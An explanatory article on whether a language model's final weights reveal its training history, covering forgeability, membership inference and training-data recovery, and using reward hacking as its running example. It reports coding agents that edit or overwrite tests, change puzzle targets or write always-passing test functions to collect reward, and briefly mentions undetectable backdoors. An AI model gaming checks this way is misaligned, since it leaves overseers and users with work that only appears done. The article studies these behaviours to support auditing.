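# Whether a model's final weights reveal the training that produced a disposition

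## Weights, training histories and dispositions

A large language model is a neural network that produces text in response to text. Its output depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed when people use the finished model. In *A Survey of Weight Space Learning*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2026) note that researchers have mostly regarded weights as the end product of training, and they survey newer work that studies weights as data. That work is relevant to someone who has a model's weights, finds that the model has a bad habit, and wants to know what in its training produced the habit. How much of this can be learned from the weights alone is disputed.

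A disposition, a more exact term than "habit", is a tendency to act in a certain way under certain conditions. Researchers measure it as a rate on a fixed set of tests. The training history is everything that went into training: the starting weights, the data and its order, the practice environments, the reward functions and their bugs, the settings, and the random seeds. The training record is the part of this history that developers logged: datasets, reward code, sampled outputs, and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training.

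### How training changes the weights

Nearly all training proceeds in small steps. At each step, a program runs the model on a batch of examples and scores the results. It then calculates the gradient, which gives the direction in which to change each weight to improve the score, and moves the weights slightly in that direction. The stages of training differ mainly in where the examples and the score come from.

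In pretraining, the examples are ordinary text, and the score rises with the probability the model assigned to the word that came next. In *Alignment Pretraining*, for example, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on 500 billion tokens (words or parts of words), then on 50 billion more from longer and better texts. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same arithmetic, but the model now imitates demonstrations, which are worked examples of good replies. Tice and colleagues used 2.15 million conversations for this stage, about 4 billion tokens over two passes, or less than 1% of what the models had already processed. The model that a later stage starts from is called the base model.

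Reinforcement learning supplies no worked answer. The model makes attempts, a reward function turns each attempt into a number, and training raises the probability of attempts that scored above average. Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LEGO-RL*, train coding agents this way, an agent here being a language model that runs commands and edits files over many turns. For each task the agent makes a group of attempts, each attempt earns a reward r of 1 or 0, and attempt i gets the multiplier

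A_i = (r_i − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r + δ),

where δ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If two of eight attempts succeed, each success gets about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Nothing in the formula depends on how an attempt earned its reward.

The environment consists of the task, the files and tools the agent can use, and the program that checks the outcome. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) explains that developers usually build a coding environment from a real bug report and its fix. They set a public code repository back to its state before the fix, give the agent the report, and afterwards run tests that fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) stresses that such tests cannot verify that the agent reached a passing patch by legitimate work.

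The checking program, or grader, is ordinary software and can have faults. A grader bug is a fault that makes the reward an inaccurate measure of whether the model did the task. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) gives short examples, including a grader that accepts the first number in a response as the answer and one that treats printed text as proof that a program works. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) documents the opposite error, in which graders gave zero to correct solutions because their reference answer was wrong. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model collects reward without doing the intended task.

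### An agent that edits tests

Some coding agents edit the tests instead of fixing the code. Du and colleagues recorded edits to test files at rates between 2.4% and 19.4% before they put defences in place. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark designed to give agents the opportunity to cheat, checks whether the test files changed, and also uses hidden tests and a language model as judge. These rates depend on how they are measured. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), Khalifa, Khan and colleagues report a model that cheated in 96.3% of cases when it always chose its most probable next token, and in 85.0% when it sampled more freely.

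The agent's habit could have come from a grader that rewarded edited tests, demonstrations that contained the habit, or a character the model had already learned in pretraining.

Khalifa and colleagues built a small environment to study the effects of the grader and the demonstrations. The model gets an arithmetic puzzle (combine these numbers to reach that target) as two files, one for the solution and one with the test, and it may rewrite both. It is rewarded when the test passes. A separate check, not used in training, determines whether the arithmetic is right, so a cheat is any attempt that passes the test but fails the check. Eight off-the-shelf models went through reinforcement learning in this environment with no demonstrations beforehand. Two learned to cheat, and the other six got better at the puzzle. A faulty grader can therefore be enough to teach some models to cheat. One of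 the two cheaters, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, left the test file alone and instead changed the target to a number it could reach. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports that, in a different set-up, reinforcement learning against an exploitable grader led a model to cheat in 49.8% of its responses by writing its own test function that always passes.

For the demonstrations, Khalifa and colleagues collected solutions to the same puzzles from a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini, and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. In about 1.2% of these, fewer than 200, o4-mini had passed by cheating when it could not find an answer. After fine-tuning on this set, the models' cheating rate on the puzzles was still near zero. Reinforcement learning then raised the rate above 96% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had stayed honest without the demonstrations. It almost always cheated by overwriting the test file.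 When the researchers removed the cheating examples and repeated the same reinforcement learning, cheating stayed near zero. Llama3.1-8B hardly cheated despite getting the contaminated demonstrations and the faulty grader, so something in the base model mattered as well.

One possible source of a disposition is a character learned in pretraining. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a language model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. If that character tends to cut corners, the model could acquire the habit along with it. Tice and colleagues tested a related idea by pretraining several versions of one model on text that differed only in what it said about AI systems. They then asked each version to choose between a well-behaved and a misaligned action in thousands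 of short scenarios. The ordinary version chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, compared with 9% for a version whose pretraining included about 1% of synthetic documents about well-behaved AIs. After identical later training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the rates were 34% and 9%.

This is good evidence that pretraining text can set a disposition that outlasts later training. It is weaker evidence about test-editing, which the scenarios did not cover. After the later training, the version with extra documents about misbehaving AIs behaved better than the ordinary one, so adding text about bad behaviour does not always make a model behave worse.

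### Two mappings

Training, T, maps a history h to weights w, so T(h) = w. Each history gives one set of weights because h includes the random seeds; the same recipe with different seeds can give different weights. Running the model maps weights to behaviour. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, call this second mapping the realization map. It takes w to the function that the network computes, meaning its output for every possible input. Both mappings can be many-to-one, in which case the result may not identify what produced it.

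Different training histories can produce the same weights. Under the formula for A_i, when every attempt at a task earns the same reward, every multiplier is zero and, as Du and colleagues note, the group contributes no gradient. Replacing a task that the agent always failed with one that it always solved therefore changes the history but not the weights. A grader so broken that it rewards every attempt also leaves the weights unchanged, whereas one that rewards only the attempts with edited tests changes them a great deal. Histories that do change the weights can also end in the same weights, since different examples can give the same update. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) proves that under strict conditions two datasets can lead to exactly the same set of possible models.

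Different weights can produce the same outputs. The standard example is swapping two neurons in a hidden layer along with all their connections, which changes the list of weights but leaves every output the same. A layer of only ten neurons has 3,628,800 such orderings. Zhao and colleagues describe a continuous version in transformers, the architecture of current language models. The attention mechanism, which relates the tokens of a text to each other, multiplies two weight matrices together, so one can transform the first by any invertible matrix and undo the transformation in the second without changing the product. Features such as the order of the neurons therefore do not affect the model's present outputs. Models that compute different functions can also share a measured disposition. For example, two agents may both edit tests in 30% of cases and differ in almost everything else they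 do.

Identifiability describes what can be recovered from the output of a many-to-one mapping. Zhao and colleagues call a network's weights identifiable up to a set of symmetries, such as neuron swaps, if those symmetries can turn them into every other set of weights that computes the same function. Mathematicians have proved this for some simple network types, and it fails for others. Similarly, a fact about the training history is identifiable from weights w if it is the same in every history h for which T(h) = w, where T maps a history to its final weights.

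The definition changes when an inspector has side information, which is anything the inspector knows besides the final weights, such as the base model's weights or a list of candidate datasets. Side information rules out some training histories, so a fact that was open among all possible histories may be settled among those that remain. The definition is also very strict, because a single far-fetched history that fits the weights can leave a fact unsettled. Practical methods therefore usually aim for an estimate that is probably right given some assumptions about how developers train models. Those assumptions are also side information, though people seldom list them.

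### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Someone might want to know a model's full training history, or only coarse facts about it, such as which base model the developer started from or what share of the data was code. They might also want to know which component of the history caused a given disposition.

Even if a model's final weights do not reveal its full training history, they may still reveal coarser facts, such as the mixture of data. If two histories end in the same weights and differ only in the order of two examples, the weights cannot reveal which order was used, but they could still reveal the mixture, which is the same in both. *WARP* (2026) estimates such mixtures from released weights. In trials where the researchers had set the proportions themselves, the method recovered the proportions of different kinds of text in the fine-tuning data of BERT and GPT-2, two small,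 old language models.

However, a coarse fact about the training data may give no information about what caused a disposition. In Khalifa and colleagues' experiment, the contaminated and the cleaned demonstrations were both puzzle solutions by o4-mini. An inspector who correctly recovered "puzzle solutions, 100%" from the weights would have the same answer for the model that cheats and the model that does not.

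Even the full training history may not reveal what caused a disposition. A complete log of the contaminated run would show a writable test file, fewer than 200 cheating demonstrations and a particular base model, but not which of these the cheating depended on. A causal claim compares the actual history with one that did not happen. Such claims vary in strength, since a component can be necessary for a disposition, sufficient for it, or both. The researchers learned that the demonstrations mattered by repeating the training without them. They did not need to know the order of the pretraining data, so it is possible to identify a cause without knowing most of the history.

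### Four views, and the auditor's interest in them

Researchers and auditors can take four positions on all this:

- The weights do not settle the history, because different histories can end in the same or nearly the same weights.
- The weights keep a usable record of training, at least for coarse facts and for inspectors with the right side information.
- The history matters little once one has the weights, because what the model will do depends on its weights as they are now.
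- Only changed training runs establish a cause, so neither the weights nor the records are enough until someone repeats the training with a component removed, added or altered.

An auditor who finds that an agent edits tests may have only its weights, and has to decide what to ask the developer for. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) reports that a released research agent typically comes with its training data but without a runnable version of its reward function. For this agent, that function would provide the evidence on whether the grader rewarded edited tests.

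The right remedy depends on which part of training produced the disposition. If a faulty grader caused it, the developer should repair the grader, and other models trained in the same environment may have the same problem. If contaminated demonstrations caused it, the developer should filter the data, and any model that learned from the same teacher may be affected. If it came with a character learned in pretraining, the problem extends to every model built on that base model, and repairing the grader may not remove it. Developers already act on guesses about the cause. The report on *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes a tendency to reward hacking in early experiments. Xiaomi countered it both by adding training data before reinforcement learning and by repairing the environments. Because it made both changes, an auditor could not tell which had worked from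 a lower rate of cheating in the finished model alone.

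## The view that weights do not settle the history

A model with a single weight can show why someone would hold this view. It multiplies its input x by the weight w. On an example (x, y), where y is the right answer, its loss (a score that training lowers) is ½(wx − y)². The gradient of the loss is (wx − y)x, and a training step multiplies this gradient by a step size and subtracts the result from w.

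Suppose training starts at w = 0 with a step size of 0.1. The example (1, 2) has gradient (0 − 2) × 1 = −2, and the example (2, 1) has gradient (0 − 1) × 2 = −2, so either one moves the weight to 0.2. At the second step, (1, 2) has gradient (0.2 − 2) × 1 = −1.8. The example (2, 1) now has gradient −1.2, but (2, 1.3) has gradient (0.4 − 1.3) × 2 = −1.8, so (1, 2) and (2, 1.3) both move the weight to 0.38. An inspector who knows the starting weight, the step size and the weight after every step still cannot tell whether training used (1, 2) twice or (2, 1) followed by (2, 1.3).

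### Forgeability

Thudi and colleagues ask how far this extends to real networks in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*. They were concerned with European privacy law, which lets people withdraw consent to the use of their data. A company may then have to show that its model no longer depends on that data.

They start from a log, a list of pairs (w_i, x_i) that gives the weights before each step and the batch of examples for that step. Write g(w, x) for the weights that one training step produces from weights w and batch x. A log is valid if

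d(w_{i+1}, g(w_i, x_i)) ≤ ε for every step i,

where d is a distance between two sets of weights and ε is a tolerance. The tolerance is there because two computers that repeat the same step rarely get exactly the same numbers. A dataset D′ forges a dataset D if every exact log on D has a valid counterpart with the same weights at every step and with batches from D′. The two datasets are forgeable if each forges the other.

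In the one-weight model, the dataset {(2, 1), (2, 1.3)} forges {(1, 2)} exactly for runs of two steps from w = 0. But {(1, 2)} does not forge {(2, 1), (2, 1.3)}, because a run on the larger dataset could begin with (2, 1.3), whose gradient of −2.6 the example (1, 2) cannot match. With ε = 0, forgeability groups datasets into classes whose members can produce exactly the same sequences of weights. With a tolerance above zero, the classes are no longer clearly separated, because small errors add up. Dataset A may match B, and B may match C, while A and C differ by more than the tolerance.

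When two datasets are forgeable, even an inspector who held every checkpoint could not tell which one was used, because both logs contain the same checkpoints. But each step of the check restarts from the logged weights, so errors do not accumulate. Training on the substitute batches from start to finish might produce different final weights. Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025) prove in *The Measure of Deception* that the final weights barely change when the loss has a single basin and the substitute's gradients stay close enough to the original's. They also construct a one-weight model with two basins, in which changing the first of 20 examples from −0.5 to 0.2 changes the final weight from −2 to 2. A forged log with a tolerance above zero is therefore weaker evidence for this view than a second training history that actually ends in the same weights.

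The main theorem in the 2021 work relies on averaging. The update from a batch is the mean of the updates from its examples. If two batches are drawn at random from the same source, both means lie near the overall mean, and their typical distance from it shrinks with the square root of the batch size. Thudi and colleagues prove that for any tolerance above zero, and for a limited number of runs of limited length, the chance that two datasets from the same source are forgeable approaches 1 as batches grow. They also prove that almost every dataset is part of a larger one that some dataset with no examples in common can forge. If nobody searches for good matches, random batches must be a million times larger to shrink the gap by a factor of 1,000.

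They then tried it on LeNet-5, a small network that reads handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. With batches of 1,000 images, they could replace batches that contained a chosen image and still reproduce the logged weights with an error of about 10⁻⁶. When they restricted the replacements to a pool of 1,000 images, a sixtieth of the dataset, the error stayed below 10⁻⁴.

If such replacements pass inspection, neither the final weights nor the full series of checkpoints can prove that a developer did not train on some example. Thudi and colleagues conclude that a claim of removal can only be about which procedure the developer ran, and that outsiders would have to verify that procedure.

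They extend the point to causes, arguing that nobody can attribute a model's failure to the presence or absence of particular examples without ruling out forged logs. That claim is stronger than the mathematics supports. Khalifa and colleagues traced cheating to a few demonstrations by comparing their own training runs, and a second dataset that fits the same weights would not change what happened in those runs. Forgeability prevents anyone from inferring the data from the weights alone, but someone who knows the data from another source can still make a causal claim.

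### Denying that an example was in the data

A membership inference attack estimates from a model whether a given example was in its training data. Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?*, asked whether a model's owner could plausibly deny a correct accusation of having trained on an example. The owner would do this by producing a training log that passes through nearly the same weights without ever using that example. For three common models, they produced valid logs of this kind for at least 98.8% of the training examples in MNIST and 87.8% of those in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. They tested the logs against five standard attacks, two of which aim to keep false accusations rare, and report that the denials held up.

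The denials failed for outliers, examples unlike the rest of the data, and Kong and colleagues prove that this failure is unavoidable for linear models. They suggest that membership attacks are better at detecting whether an example resembles the training data than whether it was part of it. If so, the weights might reveal that a developer trained on photographs of dogs without revealing which photographs. The researchers also limit their result to accusations from outside, since developers who run these attacks on their own models before release already know what was in the data.

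### Counting and rounding

Counting also supports the view for large models. The models with 6.9 billion weights that Tice and colleagues pretrained can hold at most about 110 billion bits, if each weight takes 16 bits. Recording a training text of 500 billion tokens takes about 7.8 trillion bits, if the vocabulary has, say, 50,000 tokens. There are therefore far more possible training texts than possible settings of the weights, so nearly all of the texts must produce the same final weights as some other text, even if everything else about training is the same.

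The count also applies to text that makes sense. If ordinary prose carries only 2 bits of information per token, 500 billion tokens carry a trillion bits, nine times what the weights can hold. So nobody can recover the whole pretraining text from the weights, and other sensible texts must produce the same weights. The count does not show whether those texts differ in a way that would matter to an auditor.

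Checkpoints saved at every training step could preserve much of the information that the final weights lose. A batch of 2 million tokens takes at most about 31 million bits to write down, far fewer than the weights can hold, so two different batches need not produce the same update.

Rounding explains part of the loss. A computer that rounds to three digits and adds 0.004 to 1.00 gets 1.00 again, so the addition leaves no trace. If it first adds 0.004 to 0.004 and then adds the sum to 1.00, it gets 1.01, so the order of the additions can matter. The same thing happens in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format. The next number above 1 in bfloat16 is about 1.008, so an update of 0.003 to a weight of 1 disappears if the computer stores the result in that format.

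Maclaurin, Duvenaud and Adams (2015), in *Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization through Reversible Learning*, ran training backwards to recover its earlier states and found that rounding destroys information needed to do so. Their training method used momentum, a running total of past gradients that shrinks by a fixed factor at each step. Every step could be undone with exact numbers. With rounded numbers, a factor of 0.9 discards about 0.15 bits per weight per step on average, or about 15,000 bits over 100,000 steps for a weight that holds only 16 or 32. The researchers got back to the start only because they had saved the discarded bits, and they also had the training data and its order, none of which is available to an inspector who has only the final weights.

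Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone can deliberately tamper with some kinds of model so that even a person with full access to the weights cannot feasibly tell them from honestly trained ones.

### Forged logs and hardware noise

How much forgeability matters in practice depends on the tolerance ε. If ε is large, almost any log passes. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) measured the error that honest recomputation produces and argue, in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, that an informed checker would set ε no higher than that.

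They trained four networks, ranging from 1,601 to 5.7 million weights, on census data, digits, photographs and film reviews. They saved every checkpoint, recomputed each step ten times and recorded the largest deviation. Deviations arise because the software picks the fastest way to run each operation on the graphics card at that moment, which changes the order of the additions. They then produced forged batches with the published methods, including the one from 2021, and compared the errors.

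| Number format in training | Largest honest error | Forged error, whole batch replaced | Forged error, one example replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | up to about 10⁻⁶ | at least 10,000 times the honest error | about 10 to nearly 100,000 times |
| float16 (mixed with 32-bit) | 4 × 10⁻⁶ to 7 × 10⁻⁵ | at least 10,000 times | about 10 to nearly 100,000 times |
| bfloat16 (mixed with 32-bit) | 7 × 10⁻⁵ to 6 × 10⁻⁴ | about 100 times | about equal to 10 times, at best |

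For the digit network in 32-bit training, the honest error on a single card was about 10⁻⁸, a hundredth of the 10⁻⁶ that Thudi and colleagues reported. A checker who knew the noise level would have caught the forgeries in most of these settings. The exception is the last cell of the table, where a forger who needs to hide one example in a batch of 100 can come close to the noise at some points in training. But the example recurs in every pass through the data, so the forger has to succeed each time, and Suliman and colleagues found that the error varied widely between stages of training.

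A tolerance can also be too strict. With the automatic choice of operations switched off, recomputation on the same card gave no error, but moving the digit network to a different model of card gave an error of about 10⁻⁶. A checker who demanded 10⁻⁸ would therefore reject an honest log from a developer with different hardware. Raising the tolerance would avoid this, but it would also let a forged log pass with larger errors.

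Baluta and colleagues (2023), in *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, take the strictest position. They give conditions that take little computation to check at a saved checkpoint and that, where they hold, prove that no other set of samples could have produced the same weights at that step. The conditions held at every checkpoint they sampled. Baluta and colleagues present the test as a way to settle lawsuits over copyrighted training data. The test depends on allowing no error, and Suliman and colleagues consider this realistic only if the original hardware and software are still available. They also point out that the proof covers substitutes from the existing training data, but leaves open whether someone could invent new examples that match exactly.

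### How rare exact matches are

Suliman and colleagues took up that gap for fully connected networks, in which every neuron in a layer connects to every neuron in the next. They prove that with a batch of one, no two different examples give the same gradient, provided each example belongs to exactly one class. With larger batches, exact matches can exist in infinite number. Their proof needs the condition

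d·b > h(d + b),

where d is the number of input values, b the batch size and h the number of neurons in the first hidden layer. For digits with 784 pixels and a batch of 32, the left side is 25,088. A first layer of 8 neurons gives 6,528 on the right and meets the condition, while a layer of 100 gives 81,600 and does not. Since d·b/(d + b) is always smaller than both d and b, the guarantee only covers networks whose first layer is narrower than both the input and the batch. Wider networks may still have exact matches, but this proof does not supply them.

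Even where matching batches exist, nearly all of them are useless to a forger, because the mathematics allows a pixel to be any real number, whereas an image file allows only 256 values. Suliman and colleagues could find matching batches with arbitrary pixel values, but knew of no efficient way to find one made of valid images, and they conjecture that the search may be infeasible. A similar obstacle should apply to text, since tokens are also discrete, although the researchers' proofs do not cover language models.

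Dixit and colleagues measured how much of the space of possible examples the matches fill. One of their cases is the squared loss from the start of this section. In the one-weight model at w = 0, the examples that match (1, 2) are those with x times y equal to 2, such as (4, 0.5) or (−1, −2). There are infinitely many, but they form a curve in a plane, so a point picked at random from the plane has probability zero of being a match. Dixit and colleagues prove that the probability is also zero when the model has d inputs and d weights.

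If near matches count as well, the curve thickens into a band. For two or more inputs, the band fills at most a fraction

(d / (d − 1)) · ε / R²

of the space of examples with inputs and answers no larger than R. With 784 inputs, R = 10 and ε = 0.001, that is about one part in 100,000. For small ε a sharper bound shrinks in proportion to ε^d, so with ten inputs, halving the tolerance divides it by about a thousand.

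The coincidence in the one-weight model also disappears if the model gets a second weight, a constant b that it adds to its answer. The loss becomes ½(wx + b − y)², and the gradient for b is the error wx + b − y. At the start this error is −2 for (1, 2) and −1 for (2, 1), so the two examples no longer give the same update. No other example gives the same update as (1, 2), and Dixit and colleagues show that this uniqueness holds for any example with a nonzero gradient.

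For general smooth losses, the bound shrinks as ε^((d−r)/2), where r is the number of directions in which an example can change with little effect on its gradient. This result is harder to use because, at a fixed tolerance ε, the bound grows without limit as the number of inputs increases, so for large inputs it is informative only when ε is extremely small. The probability results also assume that the data follow a smooth distribution, which text does not. They support the idea that chance matches are rare in simple models, but they give little direct information about a transformer with billions of weights.

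### Existing and plausible histories

The first half of this evidence shows that some other training history fits the weights. An auditor usually needs to know whether a plausible one does, meaning one that a developer might have run with the usual kinds of data and settings.

In the one-weight model, a training history can fit the weights perfectly and still be implausible. If training repeats the example (1, 2) for many steps, w rises towards 2. A rival history that always uses the input 2 produces the same weight at every step if the correct answer is 1 at the first step, 1.3 at the second, 1.57 at the third, and so on up towards 4. But no one would collect a dataset in which the same question has a new answer each time, so a little knowledge of how people gather data is enough to reject this history.

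Dixit and colleagues hope that forgeries can be detected this way, because a forger must use highly atypical examples. But the rarity of matching examples does not by itself make them atypical. Any example close enough to the original has nearly the same gradient, so a near-copy is a match and looks normal. *zkUnlearner* (2025), which proposes a way to prove that a developer has removed data, treats such near-copies as a serious threat. Forcing the developer to pick batches at random does not remove the threat, since a batch with the near-copy gives nearly the same update as one with the original.

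For the cause of a disposition, it hardly matters which of two near-copies was in the training data, because replacing a demonstration of test-editing with an almost identical one leaves test-editing in the data. In a privacy dispute, though, it may be decisive whether a sentence came from one person's file or from an identical copy in someone else's.

Suliman and colleagues report another result that counts against applying forgeability to dispositions. The error of a forged log was small when the model already did well on the example being replaced, and large when it did badly. An example the model handles well has a small gradient and barely changes the weights, so another example with little effect can replace it. Together with the failure on outliers that Kong and colleagues report, this suggests that the examples most likely to give a model a new habit, those from which it still has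 much to learn, are among the hardest to replace without a large error. This is only a suggestion, since both groups studied small classifiers, and a habit could also develop from many examples with small effects.

These tests all compare logs that pass through the same weights at every step. An auditor who has only the final weights must also consider histories that passed through different weights, including retraining that restores an earlier solution. Suliman and colleagues report that the known false logs of this kind depend on steps that barely change the weights, and that someone checking the developer's training record could notice such steps. They consider it an open question whether ordinary training steps could produce the same model through two different sequences of weights.

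The count of bits guarantees that many pretraining texts would have given the agent that edits tests the same weights, but most of the differences between those texts would be irrelevant to the habit. The causes an auditor needs to tell apart are a faulty grader, contaminated demonstrations and a character learned in pretraining. None of the work on forgeability shows that two of these would end in the same weights, or even in weights that are hard to tell apart. Khalifa and colleagues' runs with and without the cheating demonstrations must have ended in different weights, since only one of the resulting models cheated regularly. An auditor with one finished model may still be unable to say which cause produced it, because they don't know what traces each one leaves.

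## The view that weights keep a usable record of training

The difference between a model's final weights and its base model's weights is the sum of all the updates in between. People who hold this view accept that the sum cannot identify every training example, but they think it still contains information about the kinds of data that produced it.

Suppose every sports article in the training data moves one weight by 2 units and another by 1, and every business article moves them by 1 and 3 units. If training moved the weights by 80 and 90 units in total, then the numbers of sports articles (a) and business articles (b) satisfy 2a + b = 80 and a + 3b = 90, so a = 30 and b = 20. An inspector can therefore work out the mixture without knowing the order or text of the articles. But the inspector must know the base model's weights, the typical update from each kind of article, and that there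 were only two kinds. The calculation would fail if both kinds moved the weights in the same direction. In real training it can only be approximate, because the update from an article changes as the weights change.

### Shares of the training data

*WARP* applies a similar idea to real networks. Since updates depend on where the weights were at the time, its researchers would ideally use checkpoints, but developers rarely release them. They construct substitutes, called pseudo-checkpoints, by interpolating between the base weights and the final weights:

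w_t = (1 − α_t) · w_base + α_t · w_final,

where α_t runs from near 0 to near 1 in 15 even steps. At α_t = 0.2, for example, the pseudo-checkpoint is a fifth of the way along.

The inspector also needs some labelled examples from every category that might have been in the data. For each example i and each pseudo-checkpoint, a program calculates the gradient g_i and the score

m_i,t = −g_i(w_t) · (w_final − w_t) / ‖w_final − w_t‖.

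Each example's score is how far a training step on it would push the weights towards their final values. Examples from categories that were common in the training data should tend to score higher. The program rescales the scores at each pseudo-checkpoint from 0 to 1 and averages them within each category, which gives a grid with one row per category and 15 columns.

The last step turns this grid into shares of the data. The simpler of two readouts averages each row to get a score m_k for category k, and then calculates

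share of k = exp(m_k / τ) / (sum of exp(m_j / τ) over all categories j).

The weights determine the ranking of the categories, but the shares also depend heavily on the constant τ, which someone has to choose. Average scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 become shares of 84%, 11% and 4% with τ = 0.1, but 45%, 30% and 25% with τ = 0.5. The other readout is a small neural network trained on models with known mixtures to convert grids into shares.

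The researchers tested this on four text datasets, using each dataset's classes as the categories: three relations between sentences (SNLI), four news topics (AG News), five review ratings (Yelp) and ten topics (Yahoo). For each dataset they drew 40 random mixtures, assembled 5,000 training examples for each mixture, and fine-tuned BERT and GPT-2 Small on each set of examples. They calculated the scores on 2,500 separate examples. They trained the readout network on 32 of the 40 models and used it to estimate the mixtures of the other eight, rotating which eight they held out.

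| Method | Average error on BERT (percentage points) | Average error on GPT-2 Small (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing equal shares | 15.4 | 15.4 |
| Membership inference | 6.3 | 14.1 |
| Formula with τ, pseudo-checkpoints | 8.6 | 12.7 |
| Trained readout, real checkpoints | 7.4 | 12.1 |
| Trained readout, pseudo-checkpoints | 4.6 | 10.4 |

The pseudo-checkpoint rows show the best result from three interpolation methods. The membership inference method in the comparison counts the examples in each category that the model handles much better after fine-tuning than before.

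The individual results behind these averages are mixed. Membership inference beat the trained readout on SNLI and Yahoo for BERT, and on Yelp and Yahoo for GPT-2. On Yahoo, the best GPT-2 result was only about half a point better than guessing equal shares. *WARP* also claims that both readouts beat all the baselines on models trained for longer, but the formula did worse than equal shares on AG News. Its error was 18.3 points after 12 passes through the data and 19.3 after 18, compared with 17.9 for equal shares. The trained readout's errors were 14.7 and 12.4 points.

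Invented checkpoints on the straight line between the two models worked better than real ones. Along that line, w_final − w_t always points in the same direction, so only the gradients change from one pseudo-checkpoint to the next. Real training takes a more erratic path because of random batches and changes in the step size. The researchers suggest that the readout network learns more easily from the straight line's smoother scores. This is plausible with only 32 models to learn from, but it can't be the whole explanation, because interpolating along a smooth arc with the same readout did worse than real checkpoints, with errors of 13.0 points on BERT and 17.2 on GPT-2.

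An inspector looking for the source of test-editing this way would need a category for it, with examples. The error would still be a problem, because cheating demonstrations made up about 1.2% of the data that Khalifa and colleagues used, and the best average error in the table is almost four times as large. The researchers also leave open whether a straight line is a useful substitute for the long, multi-stage training of current language models.

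### Substitute data and reconstructed data

In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) try to find actual texts rather than estimate shares. Their method starts with a public collection of text, labels it using the fine-tuned model, and picks texts one at a time so that their combined gradients line up with the difference between the base and final weights. To reduce computation, they use only the last layer's gradients and compress them. They assume that the inspector has the base model and knows how the developer fine-tuned it, including the number of steps.

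They judged the selected texts by training a new model on them. In one test the original model was a GPT-2 with 355 million weights that sorted news articles into four topics. A new model trained on 1,000 selected Wikipedia passages reached 80% accuracy on the same task, compared with 66% for randomly chosen passages and 88% for the real data. On a task with 14 categories, the selected passages gave 60%, the random ones 40% and the real data 88%.

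For Llama 3.2 models fine-tuned on web text, the measure was perplexity, which falls as a model assigns higher probability to the test text. On the 3-billion-weight model, perplexity was 2.30 with the selected texts, 3.31 with random texts and 2.01 with the real data. On the 1-billion-weight model, the method reached 2.61, but choosing the texts with the lowest perplexity gave 2.63, so comparing weights added almost nothing.

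The selected texts worked as a substitute for the training data but did not closely resemble it. Morris and colleagues measured the distance in meaning between the selected texts and the real ones. For the news task, the distance was 1.11 for random passages and 1.07 for selected ones, compared with about 0.69 when they replaced the selection entirely with real examples. For the Llama models, the selected and random texts were almost the same distance from the real data. The selected texts were closer to the real data when the public collection included some of it, so the method can help locate texts that someone already suspects were used in training.

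This is evidence for both of the first two views. The weights contained enough information to find useful training data, but that data differed from what the developer had used. If a similar search found demonstrations of test-editing, the auditor would know that they fit the change in the weights, but not whether the developer had trained on them.

For images, researchers have tried to rebuild the training data from scratch. The best-known method, from Haim and colleagues (2022) in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, relies on implicit bias, the tendency of training to prefer some solutions among all those that fit the data. When certain classifiers train for long enough, their weights approach the solution that separates the classes with the widest margin. In that solution, up to scale, the weights satisfy

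w = sum over i of λ_i · y_i · ∇f(w; x_i),

where x_i is a training image, y_i is its class (+1 or −1), ∇f is the gradient of the network's output with respect to the weights, and λ_i is a number that is zero for every image not on the edge of the margin. Someone who has w can search for images and values of λ_i that satisfy this equation.

Very different data can satisfy this condition. For example, if a classifier has two weights and output w · x, then ∇f is x. The two examples (1, t) and (1, −t), both of class +1, give w = ½(1, t) + ½(1, −t) = (1, 0). This holds for every t, so examples at t = 0.1 and t = 1,000 fit the same weights perfectly. Choosing between them requires knowing something about what the data should look like.

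Runkel and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Reconstruction*, found that a search starting from random images can produce realistic images that resemble training data but were never part of it. Their experiments covered only very simple networks. This type of reconstruction also does not carry over directly to language models because, as Morris and colleagues point out, it adjusts the input gradually by following gradients, and text made of discrete tokens can't change gradually.

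### The size of the dataset

Someone reconstructing training images also needs to know how many there were, so that they know when to stop. Salama, Kahana and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights*, estimate this number for image generators. They suggest a photo agency could use the estimate to bill customers for the images they train on.

LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that takes relatively little compute. It keeps the base weights W fixed and learns an addition to them, the product of two thin matrices, so W′ = W + BA. Salama and colleagues noticed that the addition tends to be larger when the model is fine-tuned on fewer images. They attribute this to the model overfitting a small set faster, meaning that it adapts too closely to those particular images.

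The method uses comparison models fine-tuned on image sets of known size. For each layer of a new model, a program calculates the singular values of the matrices, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. It then finds the comparison model with the most similar values and records that model's dataset size. The size recorded for the most layers is the estimate for the new model.

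When the possible dataset sizes were 1 to 6 images, the method's answer was exactly right 69% of the time and wrong by 0.36 images on average. Accuracy was 86% when the possible sizes were 1, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, and 92% when they were 1, 50, 100, 500 and 1,000. These choices were easier because the sizes were further apart. The method picks from a short list of sizes that the comparison models cover, and it was not tested on telling 500 images from 510.

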